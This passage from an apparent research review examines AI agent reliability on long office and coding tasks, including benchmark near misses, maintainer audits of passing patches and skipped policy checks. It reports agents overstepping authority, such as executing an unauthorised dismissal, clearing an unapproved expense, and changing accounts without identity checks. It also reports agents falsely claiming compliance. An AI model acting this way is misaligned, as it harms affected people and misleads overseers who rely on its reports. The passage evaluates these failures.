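To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with a correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell, and larger models were no less susceptible to these errors. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, were largely unaffected by them. Most current agents use such models, so a record of past mistakes may harm them less than these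 results suggest, although reasoning doesn't remove a wrong entry from a shared form.

In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items in a single prompt and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given that item alone. Success rates declined slightly up to somewhere between 20 and 100 items, then fell sharply. At 2,000 items, every model's success rate was below 20%.

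Requiring an exact total is close to all-or-nothing scoring, which explains part of the collapse. A model that judges 99.9% of reviews correctly will get all 2,000 right only 14% of the time, although opposite errors can cancel out in the total. Models also made mistakes when adding up, and some gave the wrong total after judging every item correctly.

The number of items mattered more than the amount of text. When the researchers more than doubled each item's length by adding irrelevant sentences, success rates hardly changed. On this evidence, fifty short receipts could be harder than five long contracts with the same total number of words.

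In a second version, the models had to list their answer for each item, which showed how the errors were spread. Grok 4 Fast made errors on individual items in 22% of its runs, and those runs averaged 117 wrong items. Gemini 2.5 Flash made such errors in 13% of its runs, which averaged between five and six wrong items. A run with 117 errors suggests that the model lost its place, whereas five or six could be separate slips. The models seldom gave any warning. They left items out in 171 of 4,620 runs and suggested working in smaller batches in only 27 of those.

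None of these models had tools. An agent could open the reviews one at a time or write a short program to add up the results, so the numbers are weak evidence of how large a batch an agent can handle.

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with tools also completed a smaller share of the work as tasks grew. It tested five newer models on 1,050 tasks that simulate work in areas such as finance, logistics and field maintenance. It measured a task's size by how much text passed between a reference program and its tools when the program did the job correctly. The average share of goals completed fell from 90.4% on the smallest tasks, at about 64,000 tokens, to 46.8% on the largest, at about a million. In six of the seven settings, the agents completed more goals on the larger tasks, but the number required grew faster.

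Many agents stopped long before they had to. Liu and colleagues looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. On the smallest tasks, 2.4% of these runs had completed less than a quarter of the goals with more than half the permitted tool calls unused, compared with 54.0% on the largest tasks. Running out of tool calls therefore can't explain most of these failures on the largest tasks.

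On the largest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 85.8% of goals but fully succeeded at none of the tasks. On the smallest, it completed 93.7% of goals and fully succeeded at 66.7% of tasks. The larger tasks also had more links between one piece of work and the next, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of complexity.

### Errors that repeat exactly

One way to make an agent more consistent over a long run is to have it work out a procedure once and store it. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, tested this with questions about a company database, such as how many orders a customer had placed. Both work at Pheo, and the method is the company's own. Four models first answered each of 42 questions three times by writing a database query. The answers "did not agree" for 38% to 74% of the questions, depending on the model.

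That measure overstates the inconsistency, because it counted any difference in the text of the query as disagreement, and two differently worded queries can return the same result. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote identical text all three times for 26 of the 42 questions, but it was correct all three times on 36. So on at least ten questions, it was correct all three times even though the text of its queries varied. For the other three models, the number was at least 19.

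A stored procedure is a query with blanks. A small model checks whether a new question fits a stored query and, if it does, fills in the blanks. Questions that don't fit go to a full reasoning model. Weber and Taneja ran 456 such decisions five times each, and the system chose the same query and values every time.

It also got 51 of the 456 wrong. In all 51, the query was right but contained a wrong value. The most common cause was a wrong end date. The query selected orders before a given date, so a question about March needed 1 April, but the small model supplied the last day of the month, which left out that day's orders. Its accuracy was 88.8%, but its consistency was 100%, so rerunning the questions would not have exposed the errors.

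Other mistakes were just as hard to notice. When asked about support tickets in the "product" category, the system searched for "product-category" and reported that there were none, when the right answer was 19. This was the only wrong answer among 39 reworded questions that the system accepted. On questions designed to test the limits of what it could handle, 13 of the 50 answers it gave were wrong.

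When errors come from a misread rule, one correction can fix every case. Weber and Taneja told the component that fills in the blanks whether the query said "before" or "up to and including", and it then got all 51 end dates right. But an office would first have to notice the error, and nobody has a reason to check a number in a report if it looks plausible.

### Extra work that the score leaves out

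An agent can also do too much. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested agents that look for work themselves. Each agent read a simulated employee's email, chats, calendar and files, listed the employee's unfinished jobs, and did them. The researchers ran 17 models three times each on 120 jobs.

Similar jobs sometimes interfered with each other. One employee received two requests on the same day to send unsent invoices, one for those with balances of 1,500 or more and the other for those past their due date. GPT-6 Luna merged them into a single job with contradictory rules, asked which rule applied and sent nothing.

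Models also reopened jobs that the employee had already finished. Grok 4.7 did this 68 times per run and GPT-5.5 about five times, yet their overall scores were almost identical, at 0.635 and 0.631. Reopened jobs didn't affect the overall score because the agent carried out only the listed jobs that matched one of the 120. They did lower a separate score for the accuracy of the list. In a real office, redoing finished work could mean sending a customer a second reply or a second copy of an invoice. The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because an agent that started on a finished job might notice and stop.

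*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced *SABench*, a test that counts unrequested changes. Eleven models each did 201 office tasks, and the grader compared every change they made with a list of permitted ones. For example, if an agent replied to a customer as asked but also commented on an internal ticket, the comment would be a violation. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included at least one unauthorised change. This includes runs on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the agent should have asked a question first. Those tasks had no goal to check, so every run was counted as meeting it. On the other 156 tasks, the rate was 4.1%. These tasks contain traps, so ordinary work may have a lower rate. But if each invoice in a batch of fifty independently had a 4.1% chance of an unauthorised change, 88% of batches would contain at least one.

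Plain duplicates seem to be rarer, at least when the agent has only one thing to enter. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) covers 200 tasks that each asked for a single new record in ServiceNow, a business software platform. An agent working through a command line created a duplicate record on 2 of the 200 tasks, and another agent with a fixed set of tools never did. The test's checks couldn't detect duplicates, so the researchers searched for them separately. An agent that loses track of its progress while entering fifty invoices has many more chances to enter one twice.

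## Counts of how many requirements failed outputs miss

In 2026, several research groups counted how many requirements each recorded failed output missed. Many were near misses, but the share varies with the model, the cut-off for a near miss, and whether the researchers counted requirements or tests.

### How close the failures came

In IDE-Bench, Mateega and colleagues gave 15 models 80 programming tasks, with five attempts at each. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each passed 11 of the 12 tests on all five attempts. A pass required all 12, so each had a pass@5 of zero. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max both passed the task. Mateega and colleagues call such near misses common but don't count them. They list five examples, two of them from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed nine of the 80 tasks on every attempt.

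For a full count, the best source is CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which a model must apply the rules and facts in a long document. The model answers in text, without tools, and each answer has to meet 16.6 requirements on average. Jin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and had a second model judge each requirement separately. Qwen3.5-4B solved 183 tasks. It missed one requirement on 243 tasks, two or three on 567, four to eight on 700, and more than eight on 206. So 810 of its 1,716 failures, or 47.2%, missed no more than three. (The paper's introduction gives 48.3%, which is the result if one leaves out 39 tasks for which the model produced no answer.)

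GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, solved 22.6% of the same tasks. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, it missed exactly one requirement on another 281 tasks. Counting those tasks as solved would raise its success rate to 37%. The model met 71.9% of the requirements on the average task, including the tasks it solved. On the tasks it failed, it met only about 64% of the requirements, missing roughly six on a task of typical length. These averages suggest that most of its failures were not near misses, although the paper describes them that way.

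*iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, makes a similar inference. Claude Opus met 81% of requirements on average, and the paper concludes that leading agents meet most requirements even on tasks they fail. But an agent that passed 60% of tasks could average 81% by meeting only about half the requirements on the others.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks, each with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages to follow. Code checked about 13 requirements per task. GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 21.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, had 21.9%. When the researchers allowed one broken requirement per trial, the rates rose to about 32% for GPT-5.5 and about 46% for Claude Opus 4.8. The all-or-nothing rates didn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 failed by a single requirement much more often than GPT-5.5 did.

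Mehta and colleagues examined 83 failed runs by the model Kimi K2.7 Code, before they trained it further. The runs came from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks unrelated to the DeepSWE-preview model. The researchers counted a run as a near miss if it passed at least 80% of the tests for the new feature. The table compares these results, with some shares calculated from the published scores.

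| Failed outputs | What counts as a near miss | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B on CL-Bench, 1,716 answers | One requirement missed | 14% |
| | Up to three missed | 47% |
| | Up to five missed | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 on CL-Bench, about 1,470 answers | One requirement missed | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 on office tasks, about 200 trials | One requirement missed | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on office tasks, about 200 trials | One requirement missed | about 31% |
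| Kimi K2.7 Code on DeepSWE, 83 runs | At least 80% of tests passed | 59% |

If a near miss is a failed output that misses only one requirement, near misses are a minority of failures for all four models. They become a majority only when the cut-off is looser. A fixed cut-off also applies equally to short and long tasks, although missing three of six requirements is much worse than missing three of sixty.

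### A fraction of tests is not a fraction of requirements

The 59% for Kimi K2.7 Code is based on counting tests. This matters because one broken requirement can make many tests fail. In the earlier example of two misplaced functions, one broken requirement out of 20 caused 16 of 137 tests to fail, so the model passed 88% of them. The task was to add features to FastAPI, a framework for building web services in Python. The eighteenth requirement asked for a component that tracks activity and has two methods, get_stats() and reset_stats(). The model wrote working functions but put them outside the component, so every test that called them on the component failed.

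Requirements have about seven tests each on average, but at least 16 tests depended on this one. If 28 had depended on it, the same mistake would have lowered the model's score to just under 80%, and the run would not have counted as a near miss.

The share of tests passed can also overstate how many requirements an output met. One failed test is enough to show that a requirement is broken, so 16 failed tests could mean 16 broken requirements. A model that passed 88% of the tests could then have met as few as four of the 20 requirements. Without knowing which tests check which requirements, a reader can't tell how many of the 59% were near misses, with only one or a few requirements broken.

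Even a direct count of missed requirements depends on how someone divided the task into requirements. In one CL-Bench task, GPT-5.1 had to write a plan for assembling a machine part according to a 12-step procedure. It inserted an extra step, which moved every later step down by one. Fastening had to be step 7, a spin test step 8 and a blueprint check step 10, and each of these was a separate requirement, so the one insertion seems to account for three of the nine requirements that the answer missed.

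### Removing the requirement that failed

The researchers who tested GPT-5.1 wanted to confirm that its 281 single-miss tasks were true near misses. They deleted the failed requirement from each task's marking scheme, had the model write new answers, and graded those against the remaining requirements. They report that 99% of the tasks passed "after three independent runs".

The new answers show that GPT-5.1 could meet the remaining requirements again and hadn't just been lucky the first time. Regrading the old answers couldn't have shown this, because all 281 would have passed by definition.

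How reliably it could do so depends on what "after three independent runs" means, which the paper doesn't specify. If a task had to pass all three times, the success rate on a single run must have been about 99.7%. If one pass in three was enough, the single-run rate could have been about 78%, assuming that all the tasks were equally hard. The difference matters to a business that will run each job once.

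The experiment also can't show why the model broke the deleted requirement. GPT-5.1 never sees the marking scheme, and the rule was still in the document, so the deletion didn't change the model's input. Rerunning the same tasks with the requirement still in the marking scheme would have been a useful comparison. Some would probably have passed, which would mean that the original miss was partly due to chance. The result also doesn't show that GPT-5.1 could have corrected its first answer if someone had pointed out the mistake, and it covers only the 19% of failures that missed a single requirement.

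### What the outputs missed

The same paper sorts the requirements of CL-Bench into two main types. Content requirements concern what the answer states, such as identifying event 4072 as the anomaly in a log. Specification requirements are rules about its form or procedure, such as using the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning" when an event number is missing. About 55% of all requirements were specification and 23% were content. For the rest, the two classifiers used to sort them disagreed or one abstained.

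When an output in the 281 tasks missed only one requirement, it was a specification requirement 75% of the time. Over all tasks, though, GPT-5.1 missed specification requirements slightly less often than content requirements (23% vs. 27%). This may be because a wrong fact tends to violate several requirements at once, while a wrong label violates only one.

The paper divides specification requirements further. The last column here combines its counts and pass rates to estimate each type's share of the misses.

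| Type of requirement | How often GPT-5.1 missed it | Share of these misses |
|---|---|---|
| Validation checks and edge cases | 19% | 38% |
| Order of steps or items | 32% | 19% |
| Things to leave out | 20% | 14% |
| Structure, such as required fields | 22% | 10% |
| Completeness | 34% | 7% |
| Basing claims on the sources | 21% | 6% |
| Exact wording | 34% | 5% |
| Role, tone and style | 41% | 2% |

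GPT-5.1 did worst on tone, completeness and exact wording, but far more of its misses were on edge cases because so many of the requirements covered them. Jin and colleagues used different categories for Qwen3.5-4B, which did worst on calculations, verification and standards, where it missed 32% of requirements, and best on conditional rules, where it missed 20%.

Mehta and colleagues found four recurring problems in Kimi K2.7 Code's failed runs: the model lost a requirement, tested too narrowly, broke something that already worked, or checked its work against a false assumption. In one task, default values had to work in both named and unnamed functions, but the model's code and tests covered only unnamed ones. In another, the model solved a one-dimensional version of a two-dimensional problem and checked the result against data based on the same mistake. That solution was far from correct,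 whatever share of tests it passed. The researchers drew these cases from tasks that the model could solve after more training, so failures that are hard to fix are probably under-represented.

The FastAPI requirement was eighteenth in a list of 20. One case isn't enough to show whether models miss requirements more often near the end of a long list, and Mehta and colleagues don't compare miss rates by position.

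The evidence about unfinished steps is better. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) had four models attempt 25 simulated banking tasks eight times each. In 574 of the 800 attempts, the model reached an acceptable main decision, but in 173 of those it didn't complete the required actions. These 173 make up 38% of all failed attempts, and 83 of them came from just three tasks.

One kind of omission can cause most of the failures on a task. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group could reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that supported the choice. Of 846 attempts, 828 picked the right restaurant, but only 220 met all nine requirements. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name their sources properly. Without the requirement to name sources, the success rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

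### Whether anyone had stated the requirement

Mateega and colleagues suggest that some of the near misses in IDE-Bench happened because the task instructions underspecified edge cases or left out requirements that the hidden tests checked, but they don't trace individual failures to these causes.

CL-Bench used an automated system to look for the basis of about 17,500 specification requirements, and three people checked samples of its work. The document stated 71.6% of the requirements outright. Another 21.1% followed from a validation procedure or data format in the document, and 2.8% from examples or repeated conventions. Seventy requirements, or 0.4%, had no basis. The remaining 4.1% were too brief to judge.

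A reader could infer only 23.3% of the requirements from the user's question alone. The rest were in a document that averages about 10,000 tokens, often far from the passage that answers the question. HANDBOOK.md also has short requests, with a median length of 53 words, and most of the rules that decide success are in the handbook. In an accounts office, a request to enter an invoice also seldom includes the rule about printer cartridges.

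These percentages cover all specification requirements, including those GPT-5.1 met. The 70 baseless requirements can account for at most 5% of its failures, unless some of the requirements that were too brief to judge were also baseless. If all 70 were among the 281 tasks where GPT-5.1 missed only one requirement, they would explain a quarter of those failures. That is unlikely, but the paper doesn't report the breakdown needed to rule it out.

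Models can break rules they have already found. In a further experiment, GPT-5.1 first wrote its own checklist of requirements from the document, then answered and used the list to check and repair its answer. The checklist covered 83% of the requirements it still missed. Panavas and colleagues likewise found that agents quoted the handbook and cited the sections they had broken.

*EverydayBench* (2026) deducts points when an output does what the user asked but misses an unstated need. In some of these cases the agent never looked into the need, and in others it did but left its findings out of its report. Whether a grader should penalise either omission is debatable, but telling an agent to reread the instructions wouldn't help with the first.

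### Is a near miss almost finished?

Mateega and colleagues describe many failed runs as "almost there" and suggest that correcting them by hand may be better than starting again. This is plausible for the FastAPI task, which a programmer who knew what was wrong could fix by moving two functions. The restaurant recommendations are also useful without changes to anyone who trusts them.

Panavas and colleagues disagree about office work. They argue that the one requirement an agent misses is often a control, such as an approval or a rule to stop, and that tolerating one broken control per job defeats the purpose of grading. In one of their tasks, a manager had to approve any unexplained item above $5,000, but the analyst responsible for a $7,500 expense had approved it himself. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the approval, mistook the analyst for the finance controller, and cleared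 the item. It then told the real controller that every large item had documented approval. The researchers' "often" is an impression from reading a selection of failures, and they don't report how many of the single misses were controls.

Some actions are also hard to undo. In another task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who wasn't one of them ordered one, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial the researchers examined. It revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure to colleagues. Even if someone corrected the staff list later, colleagues would already have been told.

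The number of missed requirements is a poor guide to how much work remains. It doesn't measure the harm already done or the work of finding the mistake.

### Finding the mistake and repairing it

In one Bank-World task, the models had to divide $40,000 among three partners. Every attempt paid out exactly $40,000, but 15 of the 32 overpaid one partner by $165 and underpaid the other two. Correcting the payments takes a few minutes once someone knows about the error. A reviewer who checks only the total will miss it, because finding it requires redoing the allocation.

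Suppose it takes four minutes to check an invoice entry and one minute to fix a faulty one. For an office that has to check every entry, the time spent per corrected entry is

checking time / share of faulty entries + repair time

If one entry in five is faulty, finding and fixing each error takes 4/0.2 + 1, or 21 minutes, of which 20 are spent finding it. If the agent improves and only one entry in 50 is faulty, the time per error rises to 201 minutes. The office has fewer errors to fix, but nearly all the time for each is spent finding it, so a faster repair would hardly change the total.

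The agent's own report is little help in finding errors. Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed run they read ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook. One agent submitted a request to an insurer with a lab result it had not opened, which had expired the day before, and then reported strict compliance.

Another option is to have the model look for its own mistakes. For GPT-5.1 on CL-Bench, adding only a repair step raised the success rate from 22.6% to 23.0%, which is within the variation between runs, and the share of requirements met fell by about four points. The full procedure, with a checklist, a check and a repair, reached 28.1% but used 91,600 tokens per task instead of 18,900. That is about 1.3 million more tokens for each additional task solved, as many as 69 ordinary answers use.

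In Jin and colleagues' method, the model lists what is right and wrong in its answer, then revises only the parts it thinks are wrong. The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5-4B's answers and what limits the gain. "Worse" means the answer moved into a group with more missed requirements.

| Requirements missed before | Tasks | Solved afterwards | Worse afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 183 | 123 | 60 |
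| One | 243 | 68 | 98 |
| Two or three | 567 | 59 | 122 |
| Four to eight | 700 | 10 | 41 |

Answers that missed only one requirement were the easiest to repair, yet the method fully corrected only 28% of them and made 40% worse. It also introduced mistakes into a third of the answers that had been entirely correct. Some of the new mistakes came from the method's first step, which is to write a new draft with a reminder of the instructions, rather than from the revisions that follow.

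Telling the model which parts to leave alone raised the net gain from 20 tasks to 80. Without that instruction, the method solved 108 tasks that had failed before and broke 88 that had passed. With it, the method solved 140 and broke 60, for a total of 263 solved tasks. If someone had known which answers were already correct and kept those unchanged, the total would have been 323.

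## Audits of outputs that were graded as passes

Researchers have used two methods to find false passes and latent failures in work that a grader accepted. Some inspect the artefact, usually a code change, for broken requirements that the original tests missed. Others start from a correct artefact and search the record of the agent's actions for checks that the agent should have made but didn't.

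### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers of open-source software projects review each proposed change (a pull request) and decide whether to merge it into the shared code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared this kind of review with automated tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large projects, and the model passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's submissions, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that these four needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time developers had taken to do such tasks from scratch. Four submissions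 are too few to give a rate. The reviewers also weren't maintainers, and they knew that an AI had written the code.

The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), avoided both of those problems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of those patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

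The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as a measure of how noisy such reviews are and divided every model's score by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than automated test scores, and unadjusted scores were 35 points lower. These gaps imply that the maintainers would have merged about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, or a little under 60% after the adjustment.

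The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. The 95% confidence interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score in the example could range from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch: it didn't solve the issue, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality. A patch rejected for poor quality can still work. Wordy code, for example, matters to the people who maintain it, but the program still runs. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more passing patches that didn't solve the issue than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and GPT-5 was weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

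Fussiness over details doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The maintainers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change, so many of the rejected ones were close. When METR applied this looser standard to the AI patches too, the models still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests. The individual reviewer may matter more. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether the reviewer was strict or the project was demanding.

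METR doesn't conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

### Stronger tests for old passes

Reviews by maintainers are slow and expensive, so other researchers run more tests on outputs that were already graded as passes. SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull request that originally fixed each issue. The developer wrote them to confirm that fix, so they may not catch an incorrect fix that works differently.

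The easiest improvement is to run tests that already exist. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They ran each project's full set of tests on patches from three agents that had passed, and 7.8% of those patches failed.

They then had a language model write tests to compare the behaviour of each agent's patch with that of the human one. The tests exposed differences in 29.6% of the passing patches, but a patch can differ from the human one and still be right. The researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 to be certainly wrong. They estimate that 11% of all passes were wrong, which inflated the agents' success rates by about six percentage points.

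One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, SymPy rejected ordinary points with an error saying their coordinates were imaginary. The agent disabled the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. This removed the false errors, but SymPy then also accepted points that had imaginary coordinates.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, cite the 29.6% as the share of passing patches that are incorrect, which is nearly three times the original estimate. In their own study, they made small, deliberate changes to the human patches and checked whether the altered patches still passed the benchmark's tests. On 77% of tasks, at least one did. This shows that the tests have gaps, but not that any agent's patch passed because of one. To find out, they wrote 1,014 new tests covering 211 tasks, and the success rates of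 the ten leading agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

One gap involved two functions in Django, a web framework. The first makes text safe to display on a web page, and the second turns web addresses in that text into links. The fix changed the format of the first function's output, so the second also had to change. An agent called Trae updated only the first function, which was also the only one the original test checked.

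The largest re-grading is in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to write tests for untested code around each fix. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed, and further tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The top agent's success rate dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. An earlier set of extra tests, from *UTBoost* (2025), had rejected only 105 (1%) of the same patches. The share of passes that an audit overturns therefore depends heavily on how thorough its tests are.

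Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches. The logic was wrong in 47. Another 35 handled the main case but missed others, so they are the most likely near misses. Most of the remaining 18 had narrower faults, such as using the wrong type of data.

Stronger tests can also be too strict. In one Django issue, Django had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The human patch converts any password to text, but 25 agent patches don't. The original test used only a text password, while the new one also includes other types, such as numbers. Whether the agents' patches deserved to fail depends on whether anyone would set a non-text password, a possibility the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention.

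The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 of them required incidental details of the human patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding those 53 tasks would still leave 1,683 rejections, or 15% of the passes. The researchers call 53 out of 500 a "false-negative rate" of 10.6%, but that is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct patches that the new tests reject.

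| Audit | How the passes were re-graded | Passes overturned | Human patches overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Review by METR's staff | 4 of 4 | None reviewed |
| METR, 2026 | Review by maintainers | About 60% of 265 | 32% of 47 |
| Wang and colleagues | Existing tests, new tests and inspection | About 11% (estimate) | Used as the reference |
| Li and colleagues | New tests | Success rates fell by 4.2% to 9.0% | None, by design |
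| Yu and colleagues | New tests | 19.8% of 11,041 | None, by design |

The last two studies don't measure how well people do, because the researchers kept a new test only if the human patch passed it. This guaranteed a human score of 100%, so comparing the top agent's 62.2% with it would be circular. When METR's maintainers judged human patches by a standard that wasn't based on those patches, nearly a third failed.

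OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that the original tests can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) tries to measure both problems, tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak. For each issue, it has a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones, and it judges tests by how well they separate the two. It started with 1,144 tasks and kept 619, leaving out those that were too easy and those whose official tests were weak or tied to one implementation.

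### A correct cancellation without the required check

A latent failure produces a correct artefact, so neither a maintainer nor a stronger test would find it by inspecting the result. The method that Rabinovich and colleagues at IBM Research published in March 2026 looks at the trace, the record of everything the agent did. It relies on guard code, which consists of short programs that decide whether a company's policy allows a particular change. A tool called ToolGuard uses a language model to generate this code from the written policy. The method then has four steps:

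1. Find each call in the trace that changes data, such as cancelling a reservation.
2. Run the guard code for that call with the same details, and note what information it looks up.
3. Search the earlier part of the trace for the same lookup, or any other that would have supplied the same information.
4. If there is none and the final database is correct, record a latent failure.

In the researchers' main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The guard code fetches the reservation and compares its booking time with the current time, so the method searches for an earlier call that gave the agent the booking time. Opening the reservation or listing all the customer's reservations with their details would count. The customer's statement doesn't count, so if the agent relied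 on it alone to cancel, the run has a latent failure, even though the customer was telling the truth and the database is correct.

The method checks only whether the agent obtained the information. An agent that opened the reservation and ignored the date would count as informed.

Six models attempted 50 airline tasks four times each. The tasks came from a corrected version of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

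| Model | Runs with the wrong final result | Runs that changed data | Latent failures, as a share of runs that changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-chat | 48.0% | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 27.0% | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 22.9% | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet4 | 40.5% | 116 | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 39.9% | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 61.1% | 144 | 8.4% |

GPT5-chat's rate is twice that of GPT-oss-120b, but the difference is less than two standard errors. The standard error was also calculated as if all runs were independent, although each set of four runs used the same task. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which model skips more checks.

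The paper's introduction describes the 8% to 17% range as applying to successfully completed runs. But the denominators must include failed runs, because Qwen2.5-72b changed data in 144 runs and succeeded in only about 78. Among its successful runs that changed data, the latent failure rate must have been at least 15%, which would put it near the top of the table. The other models' rates would also rise if some of their data-changing runs failed.

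The check agents skipped most often was confirming that a new flight had the status "available" before moving a customer onto it. The researchers had added a tool for this check, though a flight search would also have counted. In other cases, agents charged or refunded the original reservation's payment method without checking that the payment method was still valid.

To test the method, one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by two agents and found latent failures in 7% of each agent's runs. The search in step 3 uses code that a language model writes in advance. The method's results matched all the human labels when Claude-Sonnet4 wrote this code, but when GPT5.1-Codex wrote it, the method flagged 17% of one agent's runs and 20% of the other's, and most of those flags were wrong. The published rates use the Claude-Sonnet4 version, but nobody labelled runs by the other four agents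 to check whether it worked as well on them.

### Broken rules in runs with a perfect score

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge whether each run followed them. They applied it to τ²-bench runs in airline, retail and telecom customer service. Of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

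Many of the violations were trivial. Across all 140 of the model's runs, including failures, 449 of the 723 violations were for writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call. GPT-4.1 broke that rule 29 times and o4-mini never did. In one perfect-scoring run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cancelled exactly the two duplicate flights the customer wanted cancelled. It lost marks for saying that the new itinerary "now makes more sense", because its instructions forbade subjective comments, and for not reopening the reservations afterwards to confirm the cancellations. The confirmation step came from AgentPex's predicted plan for the task, so skipping it didn't necessarily break an airline rule.

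Other violations could do real harm. In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without verifying their identity. Neither of the other models did this, although all three had similar success rates. The 83% figure counts a missed identity check the same as a friendly remark, so it doesn't measure risk. It is also for a 2024 model.

Sharma and colleagues recognise that developers would soon ignore alerts if a tool reported every stylistic slip alongside serious breaches. They also warn that overlapping rules can penalise one mistake twice. People checked 13 of the violations AgentPex flagged in telecom runs and agreed with all of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and comes from only one of the three settings.

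### Rates per run and rates per call

*PolicyGuide*, published in August 2026, describes a system in which a second language model follows a flowchart of the company's policy and tells the agent which step comes next. Its audit also uses guard code, but counts calls instead of runs. It reports the share of data-changing calls in successful runs that lacked at least one required lookup. For GPT 5.4 alone, this share was 25.4% on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks. With PolicyGuide, it was 15.6% and 34.7%.

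These figures don't show that GPT 5.4 skips checks more often than GPT5-chat, which had a latent failure rate of 17.3%. One rate is per call and the other is per run, and either can be higher for the same behaviour:

| Ten successful runs | Runs with a skipped check | Calls with a skipped check |
|---|---|---|
| Nine runs make one checked change each, and one makes six unchecked changes | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
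| Every run makes five changes and skips the check on one | 10 of 10 (100%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The two audits also used different sets of runs. PolicyGuide's audit covers only successful runs on tasks where the policy allowed a change, whereas IBM's denominator includes failed runs.

For each telecom task, two of the paper's authors listed the required steps, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it, and the order in which they had to happen. In its successful runs, GPT 5.4 working alone satisfied 86.4% of the applicable checks, but it satisfied all of them in only 28 of 79 runs (35.4%). The call-level audit of the same runs found no skipped lookups. The paper attributes this to the audit's limits, since the guard code couldn't check things like whether the customer had agreed to a price.

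### Does a skipped check matter if the outcome is right?

On one view, a latent failure isn't a failure. A customer who booked that morning was entitled to cancel, so looking up the date would only have taken time. Sharma and colleagues raise a similar doubt about agents that add up prices without the calculator their instructions require. If the total is right, the agent has saved a step, and the instructions may not distinguish mandatory rules from advice.

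The objection is sound for one finished job, because there is nothing to correct. Skipping a check is also harmless in future jobs if the check could never change the result, for example if the booking system itself refuses late cancellations. A firm might also reasonably drop a check that costs more than the mistakes it prevents.

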